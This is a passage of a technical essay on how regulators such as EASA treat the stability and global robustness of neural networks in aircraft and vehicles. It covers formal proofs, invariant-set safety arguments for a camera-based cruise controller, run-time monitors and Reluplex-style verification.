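LM-11 covers a different kind of stability, which is how much a network changes when it is retrained on slightly different data. For example, a developer might correct a few mislabelled examples and train the network again. Training could produce exactly the same network every time, and that network could still have a steep ramp like the one in the brake example. Meeting LM-11 therefore helps to show that training is repeatable, but it doesn't show how the finished network responds to a noisy sensor.

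### How LM-12 matches global robustness

Under LM-12, the applicant should verify the trained model's stability "covering the whole AI/ML constituent ODD". The constituent is the part of the system that contains the network. LM-12 gives no numbers, but under LM-02, a planning objective, the applicant should define stability metrics and acceptable levels for them. The size of the perturbations should be representative of the ODD.

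Together, these two objectives specify all the parameters of global robustness. The ODD determines the input domain X, the representative perturbation gives δ, and the acceptable level gives ε. If the applicant's metric is the largest change in an output, the requirement is exactly (δ, ε)-global robustness on X.

The applicant could also choose a weaker metric, because LM-02 leaves the choice open. In the brake example, raising the closing speed by 0.01 changes the brake command by about 0.01 on average, but by 0.2 at the worst point. The network would therefore meet a limit of 0.05 on the average change but not on the largest change. To judge a claim of compliance with LM-12, a reader first needs to know which of the two the applicant measured.

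Translating the ODD into X can also be hard. The translation is fairly direct for ACAS Xu, because the operating conditions and the network's inputs are the same quantities. The ODD of a runway camera might list altitude, visibility and time of day, but no formula turns those conditions into a set of images, so a requirement that is clear in words cannot be stated mathematically.

The evidence EASA anticipates concerns perturbations that the applicant expects in operation. A bound in the maximum norm covers every combination of changes up to δ, including some that no real sensor would produce. In this respect, a proof of global robustness would show more than LM-12 requires.

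### What EASA would accept as evidence

For LM-12, EASA anticipates verification cases throughout the ODD, including nominal cases, singular points, and edge and corner cases. How much these cases reveal depends heavily on which ones the tester picks. In the brake example, the inputs 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 are natural nominal cases, and 0 and 1 are natural edge cases. With δ = 0.01, the command does not change at any of the six. A tester who also includes x = 0.5, where the ramp begins, will find that raising the input to 0.51 changes the command by 0.2, the largest change in the domain.

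One test case can be enough to find the true ε, but the tester has to know where to put it. If singular points are defined by the requirements, the tester would look where the required behaviour switches and miss a steep ramp that training created elsewhere. If they are defined by the network's structure, they would include every place where a ReLU switches on or off, and a network with 300 ReLUs has far too many of those to test one by one.

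For LM-13, EASA suggests a wider range of tests, including bad weather for a camera, inputs from outside the expected distribution, and "adversarial" cases not derived from any requirement. EASA also calls formal methods a promising means of compliance, but says that in the current state of research they "appear to be limited to local evaluations".

EASA made this remark after sponsoring research on the subject. In the ForMuLA project, EASA and the avionics company Collins Aerospace studied where formal methods could fit into the development of machine-learning systems. They tried some of the methods, including stability checks, on a network that predicts how much longer an aircraft component will last.

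EASA also suggests a more modest use of these tools, in which an optimisation program searches for harmful inputs and the network is then retrained on them. This can improve the network, but it proves little by itself. If the search is incomplete, it can miss harmful inputs. Retraining also produces a different network, so the applicant has to repeat any proofs and tests that applied to the old one.

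Under LM-16, the applicant should confirm that verification is complete. The performance evaluation should cover all pairs of ODD parameters. If the ODD has five parameters, each divided into ten intervals, there are 1,000 possible pairs of intervals from different parameters. Each test covers ten of these pairs, so about 120 well-chosen tests can cover them all. The stability evaluation should cover the whole ODD, which in this example has 100,000 combinations of intervals. EASA does not say how many cases in each combination would be enough.

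### Keeping a guarantee in the installed version

EASA's strongest statement about formal methods concerns IMP-06. After training, engineers convert the network to run on aircraft hardware, which may use less precise arithmetic. Under IMP-06, they should verify that the conversion has not adversely altered the properties they defined. EASA expects this to require "specific verification methods" and gives formal methods as its example.

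If the trained network F has a proved ε, the installed version G can inherit a slightly weaker bound. Suppose that the outputs of F and G never differ by more than τ for the same input anywhere in X. Then for any x and x′ within δ of each other,

|G(x) − G(x′)| ≤ |G(x) − F(x)| + |F(x) − F(x′)| + |F(x′) − G(x′)| ≤ ε + 2τ

With ε = 0.2 and τ = 0.01, the installed network's outputs can differ by at most 0.22. But τ has to bound the difference between F and G over the whole domain. Comparing them on a test data set gives the largest difference on those inputs only, and using that figure in the formula would turn a proof about all inputs into an estimate. An applicant could avoid having to bound τ by proving global robustness directly for G, with its actual arithmetic.

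EASA also asks for evidence of a different kind about untested inputs. LM-04 calls for a "generalisation bound", which limits how far a network's average error in service can exceed its average error in development. One formula in the concept paper says that, with probability at least 1 − p, this gap is smaller than

√((d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/p)) / n)

Here n is the number of training examples and d measures the complexity of the functions that the chosen type of network can represent. With d = 100,000 and ten million examples, the bound is about 0.23, so a network with a 1% error rate in training could have an error rate of up to 24% in service. Guaranteeing a gap below 0.01 would take about 12 billion examples. EASA notes that such bounds are often too loose for large networks. Belkacem and colleagues obtained useful bounds for moderately sized networks, but inconclusive ones for deep networks.

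Even a tight generalisation bound would not replace global robustness, because it limits the average error over the inputs the network is likely to receive. A small region where the outputs change wildly hardly affects that average.

### From guidance to rules

A concept paper is not binding by itself, but EASA can apply it to a particular project through a special condition, an extra requirement for designs that the existing rules do not adequately cover. EASA issued one such condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), after applicants proposed to include trained neural networks in their designs. It refers to the specifications for small aeroplanes, and under it the applicant must demonstrate compliance with each applicable objective in the concept paper's first issue, from December 2021. Under this kind of condition, the applicant and regulator can still discuss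 what evidence meets the objectives.

EASA is also preparing general rules under a task called RMT.0742. EASA's terms of reference name Issue 02 as the basis for this work and divide it into three parts:

- a framework for trustworthy AI that responds to the EU AI Act
- generic means of compliance and guidance
- changes to the rules for particular areas of aviation

In November 2025, EASA published draft specifications for AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, which create no obligations yet. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale, for its *Navigating the Runway*, that the framework includes processes for verifying performance and robustness. EASA also said it would at first limit how critical AI systems may be, and that safety-related systems may not keep learning in service. According to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a post on the drone blog 120magl, the draft excludes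 systems whose failure could be catastrophic. If that exclusion stays, the new rules will not at first cover the systems for which a regulator would have the most reason to require a proof.

The public comment period on the draft closed in March 2026. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not yet published its responses and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

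In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), symbolic AI (reasoning from explicit knowledge) and Level 3 systems, which may operate without a person present. EASA's announcement does not mention changes to the stability or robustness objectives.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, reports that EASA considers it impossible to verify every behaviour of a learning system and aims for "bounded and managed uncertainty" instead. This position doesn't rule out proofs of global robustness, which concern only one property, but it suggests that EASA doesn't expect every applicant to produce one.

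In September 2026, EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities about its approach, listing "robustness testing" among the evidence for AI assurance. It suggested that authorities ask how an applicant has verified that a model has the required robustness properties, which the applicant could answer with either tests or proofs.

### The industry standard and the FAA

Regulators often accept industry standards as a means of compliance, as the FAA does with DO-178C. For machine learning, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been jointly writing a document, ED-324/ARP6983, targeted for publication in June 2026. In slides from August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) define a "machine learning constituent" as one or more models and the data processing needed to run them, treated as a single unit for assurance.

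Under this definition, if an ACAS Xu constituent contained all 45 networks and the logic that chooses between them, a robustness claim would also have to cover the jumps between networks, which 45 separate proofs would leave out. The constituent also includes the step that rescales the sensor readings, so δ should describe errors in the readings before rescaling.

Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, a set of slides from a research event in Toulouse, links robustness in the ARP6983 process to the absence of unintended functionality. The example is a surrogate model, a network that stands in for another, usually slower, calculation. Around a chosen input x₀, Ducoffe draws a box that extends 5% in each direction and sets a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ for each output fᵢ. The network passes if

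the largest value of max(fᵢ(x) − uᵢ, lᵢ − fᵢ(x)), over all outputs i and all x in the box, is at most 0

The first term is positive when an output is too high, and the second is positive when an output is too low. If the maximum is at most zero, every output stays within its limits for every input in the box. This proof covers infinitely many inputs, but it is local because it applies only inside the box.

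Ducoffe also lists partial monotonicity as a requirement for surrogate models, meaning that raising certain inputs should never move the output in the wrong direction. For instance, more wear on a part should never increase its predicted remaining life. Like global robustness, this is a two-run property, so engineers already have practical reasons to want proofs about pairs of inputs.

The FAA is at an earlier stage. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), the final report of an FAA research project that ran from 2021 to 2024, recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes. It also examines run-time assurance, in which a separate mechanism monitors the system in operation and intervenes if necessary. These are research recommendations, and the new standards have not yet been written.

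NASA (2024) lists formal methods as one way to produce evidence for such an approval, along with coverage analysis and, where it applies, traceability. A proof can therefore be used as evidence, but this doesn't settle when a regulator should require one.

### What EASA's own research project found

EASA commissioned the MLEAP project to find practical ways of meeting the objectives in its concept paper. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the formal verification tool developer Numalis carried out the project over two years, working on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in images of aircraft, and replacing the ACAS Xu tables with a neural network.

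Belkacem and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness and stability properties that current technology can verify are local, except that global verification is possible for some systems with few inputs. This exception qualifies EASA's remark about local evaluations, since the decision networks in the ACAS Xu literature have only five inputs each. Networks that process speech or images have far too many inputs for it to apply.

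The project compared statistical methods, which calculate metrics on test data, with formal methods and with empirical methods such as field trials and expert judgement. Belkacem and colleagues rate both statistical and formal methods as suitable for assessing the stability of a trained model and of its installed version. Statistical methods scale up by sampling, and formal methods by checking stability locally. Field trials and expert judgement give less confidence, but Belkacem and colleagues suggest they may be adequate when the stakes are low.

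Only formal methods are rated "suitable" for determining which states a system can reach (reachability), because this requires strong guarantees. Statistical methods are better at exploring corner cases, with formal methods in support. Belkacem and colleagues therefore recommend combining methods to cover as much of the input space as is feasible.

"As much as possible" is a lower standard than LM-12's, which covers the whole ODD. The project's results do not commit EASA to anything, and Belkacem and colleagues judge that meaningful validation is still possible despite the limits of current proofs. The lower standard is probably the most realistic one for an applicant with an image network, but it will leave some parts of the input space with neither a proof nor a test.

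### The EU AI Act and other sectors

The EU AI Act is binding law, but its robustness requirements are broad. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. These systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and developers may use backup systems to achieve robustness. Where appropriate, developers must also guard against inputs designed to make a model fail. Article 15 sets no values for δ or ε and does not require a mathematical proof.

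These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as safety components in the electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

The Act applies Article 15 to aircraft systems only indirectly. Article 108 changes EU aviation law so that future rules on AI safety components must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. Aircraft makers will therefore meet Article 15 mainly through the rules that come out of EASA's work, and the broad wording gives EASA considerable freedom to decide what evidence to require. The Act treats cars similarly.

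International standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them mandatory, but they can supply methods that the law does not. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) gives developers a methodology for using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, but does not require them to attempt a proof. Its draft companion on statistical methods, 24029-3, defines stability as the ability to produce "invariant output under specified perturbations". No useful classifier can meet this definition over a whole connected domain, so the developer has to specify where the output should stay the same, or how much it may change.

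For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends existing safety standards to AI. It centres on an assurance argument, a structured case that explains why the remaining risk is acceptable and cites evidence for each step. A proof of global robustness or a test campaign could serve as evidence for one of these steps.

Guidance in other fields is similarly open. The University of York's *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model* accepts either testing or static analysis, which examines the model without running it on test cases. For testing, it focuses on whether the test data cover enough and are separate from the training data. The UK's nuclear regulator, ONR, warns that testing can miss edge cases in poorly behaved AI models.

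### Proof or well-chosen tests

Under the stricter of two readings of EASA's objectives, a model must be stable everywhere in the ODD, which a finite number of tests cannot show. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) leans toward this reading. It interprets objectives including DM-08, on data coverage, and LM-16 as requiring complete verification across all operational dimensions, with evidence that the ODD contains no safety gaps. It reports that EASA suggests dividing the ODD into small boxes, called hypercubes, and checking how much data each one contains and how stable the model is within it.

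Under the looser reading, an applicant can comply with carefully selected tests. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) presents autoSAFE, a method that derives an ODD from data. For LM-12, it proposes using this ODD to choose nominal cases, cases near the boundary and cases in thinly covered areas. The paper states that its stability checks prove nothing about arbitrary perturbations.

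The wording of LM-12 supports the strict reading, but almost all of the context supports the looser one. EASA lists verification cases as the anticipated evidence and does not mention formal methods under LM-12. Under LM-13, it says that formal methods seem limited to local evaluations, so it probably did not intend LM-12 to demand a global proof from everyone. In aviation, "verification" is also a general term for reviews, analyses and tests, and seldom means a mathematical proof.

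But the looser reading has a gap too, because nobody has said how many tests are enough. Dividing the ODD into hypercubes does not answer that question. Five inputs, each divided into ten equal intervals, give 100,000 hypercubes. Suppose each hypercube gets one random test, and the network has a steep patch, entirely inside one hypercube, that a test can detect only if every input falls within a window 7% of its range wide. Each window covers 70% of an interval, so the test in that hypercube finds the patch with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The patch would probably go unnoticed, even though a coverage report would show 100% because every hypercube contains a test.

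Formally verifying each hypercube, with a margin of δ around it, would find the patch or show that none exists. The same division of the ODD can support a weak claim or a very strong one, depending on how the applicant checks each hypercube. Proofs are harder to obtain, and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a comparison of tools for air-to-air collision avoidance that found none that was both complete and scalable.

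Which reading is right depends on the network. LM-12 as written does not require a proof, and if a regulator insisted on one for a camera network, nobody could state precisely what had to be proved. For a network with five numerical inputs, the domain is easy to write down and a global proof may be feasible. An applicant who offers only tests for such a network should expect the regulator to ask why.

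## From a bound on the network to the safety of the vehicle

Control engineers want global robustness because it gives them a number they can use in a safety proof for the whole vehicle. Established methods in control theory can show that a vehicle stays safe with an imperfect sensor, provided the engineer knows the sensor's maximum error in advance. A radar's data sheet lists that error, but a neural network that estimates distance from camera images has no data sheet. A proved bound ε on the network's output variation can supply part of the missing information.

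*Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) makes this argument by separating a run-time problem from a design-time one. At run time, the vehicle must determine from the image it has just received whether it will stay safe for the next few seconds. Local bounds usually take too long to compute for this, and they cannot cover images the camera has not taken yet.

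At design time, the engineer asks whether the vehicle will stay safe indefinitely, whatever images the network receives. The calculation that answers this can run for days because it happens only once, before the vehicle goes into service. Wang and colleagues point out that it needs a global robustness bound.

A global bound is pessimistic because it has to cover the worst image. In one experiment, a small network processed images of handwritten digits and gave outputs between about −0.1 and 1.2. For pixel changes of up to 0.01, the proved limit on the output change averaged about 0.1 over 100 images, but it was 0.29 for the worst one. A design-time proof would have to use a limit of at least 0.29 for every image.

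### How much sensor error a controller can take

The other half of the argument concerns the controller. Wang and colleagues' 2021 example is an electric motor whose speed and current must both stay between −0.5 and 0.5. They start with the set of states the motor may be in and calculate the set it may reach one step later:

Xₖ₊₁ = (A + BK)Xₖ ⊕ (−BK)[−η, η] ⊕ EW

The matrices A and B describe the motor, K is the controller, η is the largest sensor error, and EW is the effect of outside disturbances. The symbol ⊕ means adding every element of one set to every element of the other. Each step therefore moves the set according to the motor and controller, then widens it to allow for sensor error and disturbances.

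With η = 0.05, the calculation showed that three of the four controllers were safe for the next 15 steps, or 0.3 seconds. It could not show this for the fourth, although all four are stable in the usual sense that the motor eventually settles. One of the three did not pass at η = 0.1. A controller can thus have a definite error budget, which an engineer can calculate before choosing a network.

A guarantee that covers 0.3 seconds is little use for a car that drives for hours. Fink and colleagues note that most methods of this kind cover only a fixed number of steps. An invariant set removes this limit. A set S of states is invariant under a given controller if, from every state in S, every allowed combination of sensor error and disturbance leads to a next state in S. If the vehicle starts in S, it is still there after one step, therefore after two, and so on forever. If S also contains only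 safe states, checking a single step from every state in S is enough to show that the vehicle never becomes unsafe.

A larger sensor error pushes the state further at each step, so beyond some η no suitable S exists. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) builds a similar idea into the controller, which picks commands that keep the state safe for every measurement error up to a stated size. Dean, Taylor and colleagues tested this controller on a simulated Segway. Designers can use the same mathematics to work out how much error a learned perception model may have.

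### The cruise-control study

A year later, Wang and colleagues joined the two halves in a simulated car that follows another car. A camera takes a 24 × 48 pixel colour image every 100 milliseconds, giving the network 3,456 input values. The network has three convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across the whole image, and two fully connected ones. The researchers trained it on 100,000 images to estimate the distance d to the car ahead. A simple controller combines this estimate with the car's own speed v, which they assume the car measures perfectly.

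The car is safe while d is between 0.5 and 1.9 and v is between 0.1 and 0.7, in the simulator's units. Write p = d − 1.2 and q = v − 0.4 for the deviations from the middle of those ranges. The next values, p⁺ and q⁺, are

p⁺ = p − 0.1q + 0.1r − 0.005u + e₁

q⁺ = q + 0.1u + e₂

u = 0.3617(p + Δ) − 0.8582q

Here u is the acceleration and Δ is the error in the estimated distance. The lead car's speed, measured from 0.4, is r, which may vary between −0.2 and 0.2. The small terms e₁ and e₂, at most 0.0005 and 0.00003, allow for inaccuracy in the equations. (The paper prints the factor on the lead car's speed as 1 instead of 0.1. This must be a slip, since a lead car driving 0.2 faster would then pull away by 0.2 every tenth of a second, and no controller could keep the distance in range.)

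To see the effect of Δ, suppose the lead car slows to 0.2 and stays there. With a perfect estimate, the following car settles at a distance of about 0.73. If the network always overestimates the distance by 0.13, the car settles at about 0.60. This leaves a margin of about 0.1 above the limit of 0.5 for the swings in distance that occur when the lead car keeps changing speed. Wang and colleagues computed an invariant set that covers all such cases and found that the car stays safe as long as the distance error never exceeds 0.14.

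They then had to show that the network stays within that budget. Let x be the image a perfect camera would take, x′ the perturbed image the network actually receives, and F the network. Then

|F(x′) − d| ≤ |F(x′) − F(x)| + |F(x) − d| ≤ 0.0568 + 0.0730 = 0.1298

The 0.0568 is a proved global ε for δ = 2/255, computed by comparing two copies of the network. This δ allows every colour value in the image to change by up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. The 0.0730 is the network's error on unperturbed images. Their sum is below 0.14, so Wang and colleagues conclude that the car is always safe under perturbations of that size.

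They also attacked the network in simulation by shifting every pixel's value in the direction that seemed to increase the error most. In more than 1,000 minutes of driving with δ = 2/255, the distance error never exceeded 0.14. At 5/255 it sometimes did, but the car never became unsafe. At 10/255, about 17% of the simulations reached an unsafe state.

The results at 5/255 suggest that the proof is somewhat conservative, since briefly exceeding 0.14 need not cause a crash. The run at 2/255 tests what the proof assumes, such as the figure of 0.0730 and the equations of motion. But it uses the same simulator that supplied the bounds on e₁ and e₂, so it cannot reveal a difference between the simulator and a real road.

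### The unproved part of the error budget

The 0.0730 is the weakest figure in the sum, and it is larger than the proved part. It is the network's worst error on any image in the dataset, and a new image could produce a larger one. With ε = 0.0568, the argument fails if the error on an unperturbed image exceeds 0.0832, which is only 14% more than the worst error in the data.

If the 100,000 images were independent samples of what the car will see, and the network had not trained on them, one could be 95% confident that no more than about 3 in 100,000 new images would exceed the observed maximum of 0.0730. At ten images a second, that rate would still allow about one an hour. Both assumptions are optimistic, because the network did train on images like these and a simulator's images are more uniform than real ones.

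Global robustness cannot fill this gap by itself. It limits the error on an untested image within δ of a tested one, but two photographs of a road taken a moment apart usually differ by more than two levels in at least one of their 3,456 values. In 2021, Wang and colleagues assumed that the network had no error of its own and wrote that bounding this error is "in general very challenging".

One response is to accept a probabilistic guarantee in place of an absolute one. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, uses a model's errors on held-out data to set a limit that a new error will exceed only with a chosen small probability, provided the new data come from the same source. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) lets this limit vary with the vehicle's state. A single limit has to be as large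 as the worst state requires, which can make the safety guarantee drastically conservative, according to the paper. On a standard test problem, in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, the varying limits gave tighter guarantees than earlier methods.

Other researchers treat the accuracy limit openly as an assumption. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) describes work on "perception contracts", which state how accurate the vision system must be for the rest of the safety proof to hold. The 0.14 in the cruise-control study could serve as such a contract. The 2025 paper's own framework checks the assumed model of perception against the environment where the system will operate, and the result is again a probability. This seems the honest way to state the claim for a camera network, because a regulator can then see that 0.0568 is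 proved and 0.0730 is measured, which is not clear from the single figure 0.1298.

### Fog is not a small change to every pixel

The perturbation bound of 2/255 describes faint noise in the camera's electronics quite well. It does not describe fog, glare or a dirty lens, which change many pixels by tens of levels. Raising δ to include them does not work, because the budget leaves at most 0.067 for ε. If ε grows in proportion to δ, it reaches that limit when δ is about 2.4/255.

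Even a δ large enough for fog would describe it poorly, because fog fades the whole scene in a coordinated way, while a bound on each pixel also allows every pixel to change independently. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about camera motion. A large enough pixel bound may contain every image the moving camera could take, but it contains so many others that a verifier can prove nothing useful.

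The input domain X has a similar problem. In the cruise-control study, X is a box with a lower and an upper limit for each pixel. An image that alternates between the two limits from one column to the next belongs to X, although no road looks like that. Including such images can only make ε larger than necessary. But if a low sun or a white lorry takes some pixels outside their limits, the proof no longer applies.

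The obvious remedy is to define a perturbation by its physical cause. Durand and colleagues, who work for the aircraft maker Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence, do this for a camera that shifts or turns while looking at a flat object, such as a runway or a traffic sign. Geometry maps each pixel of the new image to a point in the old one, and interpolation at that point gives the pixel's value. As the camera moves, this value follows a curve, for example from dark to light as the point passes from a sign's black border to its white lettering. The method places straight lines above and below the curve, then uses a limit on the curve's steepness to guarantee that it stays between them. A verifier checks the network on all images whose pixel values lie between these lines.

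For a network that decides whether a runway is visible, the method could certify only 16% of test images against camera shifts of 10 centimetres. It could certify only 1% against rotations of one degree, and a real aircraft's camera will surely rotate by more than that. For a traffic-sign network, it certified none of 100 images against any of six camera motions, each of up to five degrees or one metre, although 178 checks across the benchmarks of this kind ran out of time. An uncertified image may still be robust, because the space between the lines includes some images that no camera motion produces. The runway network also had no training for robustness.

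*veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) examines an airborne wildfire detector made by Elbit Systems. A distant fire appears as a tiny blurred spot, and the blur varies slightly from one sensor to the next. Four numbers describe the spot: two for its position within a pixel, one for the blur and one for the fire's intensity. The researchers had a formula for the spot from the sensor's manufacturer. They trained a small network to imitate it and placed that network in front of the detector, so the verifier had to search a four-dimensional box instead of an image with 1,250 values.

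For each of 2,011 background images, the verifier checked whether the detector would report the fire for every allowed combination of the four numbers. It proved this for 548 images, found a counterexample for 212 and hit the four-hour limit for the remaining 1,251. Checking whether a stronger fire ever lowers the detector's score below its starting value was simpler and took at most five minutes per image. This happened for 877 of the images, or 44%. Developers can use such counterexamples to find backgrounds on which the detector is unreliable and retrain it.

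*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that most real-world changes, such as snow, have no simple mathematical expression, so it uses generative models that have learned how changes in weather or lighting affect an image. The perturbations considered are then those the generative model can produce.

All these checks are local, because each one starts from a particular image. To say something about every image, an engineer also has to generate the scene. Suppose a renderer g turns the vehicle's state s and a few physical conditions z, such as the lighting, into an image. The engineer can then ask for

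|F(g(s, z)) − d(s)| ≤ 0.14 for every s and z in a stated range

where d(s) is the true distance in state s. This is a stronger result than global robustness for the cruise-control argument. It limits the network's whole error, including the part that Wang and colleagues could only measure, and its domain is a small box of physical quantities. The weak point is now the renderer, because a proof about rendered images holds for a real camera only to the extent that the two agree.

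### Verifying the whole loop

An engineer who has a renderer may not need a separate error bound, because a program can follow the entire loop, from state to image to command to next state, and calculate which states the vehicle can reach.

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) did this for a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance from a 32 × 32 pixel camera image, and another turns the estimate and the speed into a braking command 20 times a second. They divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and simulated many runs from each cell to look for a crash. If they found none, they calculated a set certain to contain every state the car could reach, splitting the problem into smaller pieces when the set was too wide to show whether the car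 could crash. In the hardest cases, they also worked backwards from the crash and showed that the car could not reach any state leading to it.

With an existing renderer for greyscale images, this procedure settled every cell. It proved 6,536 safe and found a crash in 3,464, whereas the best earlier method had left 3,868 undecided. Not every crash is a failure of the network, since in some cells the vehicle probably starts too close and too fast for any brakes to stop it in time. Most of the proofs came from working backwards, and the calculation took 1,043 hours on a powerful graphics processor.

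For colour images, Akinwande and colleagues built their own renderer. Earlier renderers were generative adversarial networks, which vary their images using random numbers with no physical meaning, so a proof over a range of those numbers does not correspond to any particular range of physical conditions. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) attributes the difficulty to conflicting aims, since the random numbers exist to make the images diverse, while verification needs a tight set of realistic ones. It uses a renderer that produces exactly one image for each state, but this leaves out all variation in weather and lighting. Akinwande and colleagues' renderer replaces the random numbers with a few inputs for physical conditions. With it, they proved 4,677 cells safe, found crashes in 3,498 and left 1,825 undecided, nearly all of which they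 had not yet analysed after 550 processor-hours.

A developer who chooses a network because it is easy to verify may end up with a car that estimates distance less accurately. The original colour benchmark estimates distance with an attention network, which weighs different parts of an image against each other and is hard to verify. Akinwande and colleagues replaced it with a simpler network for their main result. In a test with about ten processor-hours for each network, they verified 120 cells with the simpler network and 10 with the original. The original's average distance error was 0.17 metres, compared with 0.38 metres for the simpler network.

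The larger limitation is that the guarantee holds for rendered images, not camera images. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects the two, and they trained and tested the renderer only on simulated frames. Global robustness could in principle provide the connection. If every real image lies within δ of the rendered one, the distance estimates differ by at most ε, and the loop analysis can include ε as an extra error. The renderers are far too inaccurate for this at present. The colour model's typical pixel error is equivalent to at least 15 levels out of 255, and the cruise-control proof allowed only two.

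The two approaches suit different purposes. Analysing the whole loop shows which starting states are safe, whereas the invariant-set argument assumes the worst error everywhere and gives a single yes or no. Loop analysis also suits emergency braking because, unlike cruise control, the task ends when the car stops, so a finite number of steps is enough. A global bound is easier to reuse because it concerns only the network. If engineers change the controller, they can keep ε and recompute the invariant set, whereas they would have to redo a loop analysis. A carmaker can also write a bound such as "a distance error of at most 0.14" into a supplier's contract as a requirement.

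### Monitors and backups

The FAA's research project also examined a different strategy, run-time assurance, in which a monitor hands control to a simple backup when something looks wrong. Engineers can certify the backup by conventional means. If the monitor and the backup are sound, the vehicle is safe even when the network fails.

The handover must happen early enough that the vehicle is still inside an invariant set of the backup, in the terms used above. Suppose a car approaches an obstacle at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. It needs 25 metres to stop, and it can travel up to another 2 metres before a monitor that checks ten times a second reacts. The monitor must therefore be set to intervene when the obstacle is at least 27 metres away.

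This works well when the danger comes from a bad command, but in cars it more often comes from bad perception. The car may calculate its stopping distance correctly but fail to detect the obstacle, and a monitor that relies on the same perception network will miss it too. *Certified Control* therefore argues that the classic safety monitor is not enough for autonomous cars. It proposes a monitor that does not depend on the main perception system. If sensor data reaches the monitor through that system, the monitor accepts it only with a check that the data was not altered on the way.

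An independent sensor is the most direct solution. If the car in the cruise-control study also had a radar accurate to 0.02, a monitor could switch to the backup whenever the radar and the network disagreed by more than 0.12. Any network error above 0.14 would then trigger the switch, even in fog or glare or for images outside X. Perhaps the car should use the radar instead of the network to measure distance. A camera network is worth having for tasks that a simple sensor cannot do, such as reading a sign, but an independent check is also hardest to find for those tasks.

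Several recent methods therefore try to judge the network's reliability from the image itself. Li, Girard and Kolmanovsky (2024), in *Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty*, run several networks on each camera image, combine their outputs with conformal prediction to estimate the uncertainty, and pass that estimate to the cruise controller along with the distance. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) starts from controllers like Dean and colleagues', which tolerate a fixed perception error, and adjusts the tolerated error when an image looks unfamiliar. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) trains a second network to correct the first one's estimates and return a range of possible states instead of a single one. It drops the requirement of perfect conformance to its perception contract as too strict for real systems. All three methods can respond to conditions that a fixed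 ε never covered, but each relies on another learned or statistical component to recognise when the network is unreliable, and such components are least dependable in unfamiliar conditions.

A monitor can also support a global proof by checking whether each image lies in X. This only requires comparing 3,456 values with their limits, which takes a tiny fraction of the 100 milliseconds available. If the image is outside X, the proof does not apply and the backup can take over. The monitor cannot check δ this way because it never receives the unperturbed image.

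How much a global proof contributes to the vehicle's safety thus depends on what happens when the network is wrong. A car that can brake gently on a straight road has a reasonable backup, so its designers can put most of their effort into the monitor. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, and some manoeuvres leave no time to hand over control, so its designers depend more on what they can prove about the network beforehand.

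## Proofs that compare two copies of a network

To prove that a trained network is globally robust, a program usually searches for a counterexample, which is a pair of inputs in X that are no more than δ apart but whose outputs differ by more than ε. If the program shows that no such pair exists, the network is globally robust for that δ and ε. The program works with two copies of the network, one for each unknown input.

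### Two copies and too many cases

Katz and colleagues described this method in 2017 for their verifier, Reluplex. The two copies have the same weights, and a constraint on each coordinate, −δ ≤ x′ᵢ − xᵢ ≤ δ, keeps their inputs close. Reluplex then searches for values that satisfy these constraints but make at least one output differ by ε or more. Any values it finds are a counterexample to global robustness, which an engineer can confirm by running the network on both inputs. If Reluplex proves that none exist, the network is globally robust.

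All the constraints are linear except the ReLUs, and computers solve large systems of linear constraints quickly. A ReLU also becomes linear once the program assumes a sign for its input. The simplest exact method tries both signs for every ReLU, so each ReLU doubles the number of combinations. Adding a second copy of an ACAS Xu network raises the number of combinations from 2³⁰⁰ to 2⁶⁰⁰.

Reluplex puts off these choices for as long as it can. It first solves the linear constraints as if each ReLU's input and output were unrelated, then repairs the ReLUs whose values don't match. If the ranges it calculates along the way show that a ReLU's input is always positive or always negative, that ReLU never needs a split.

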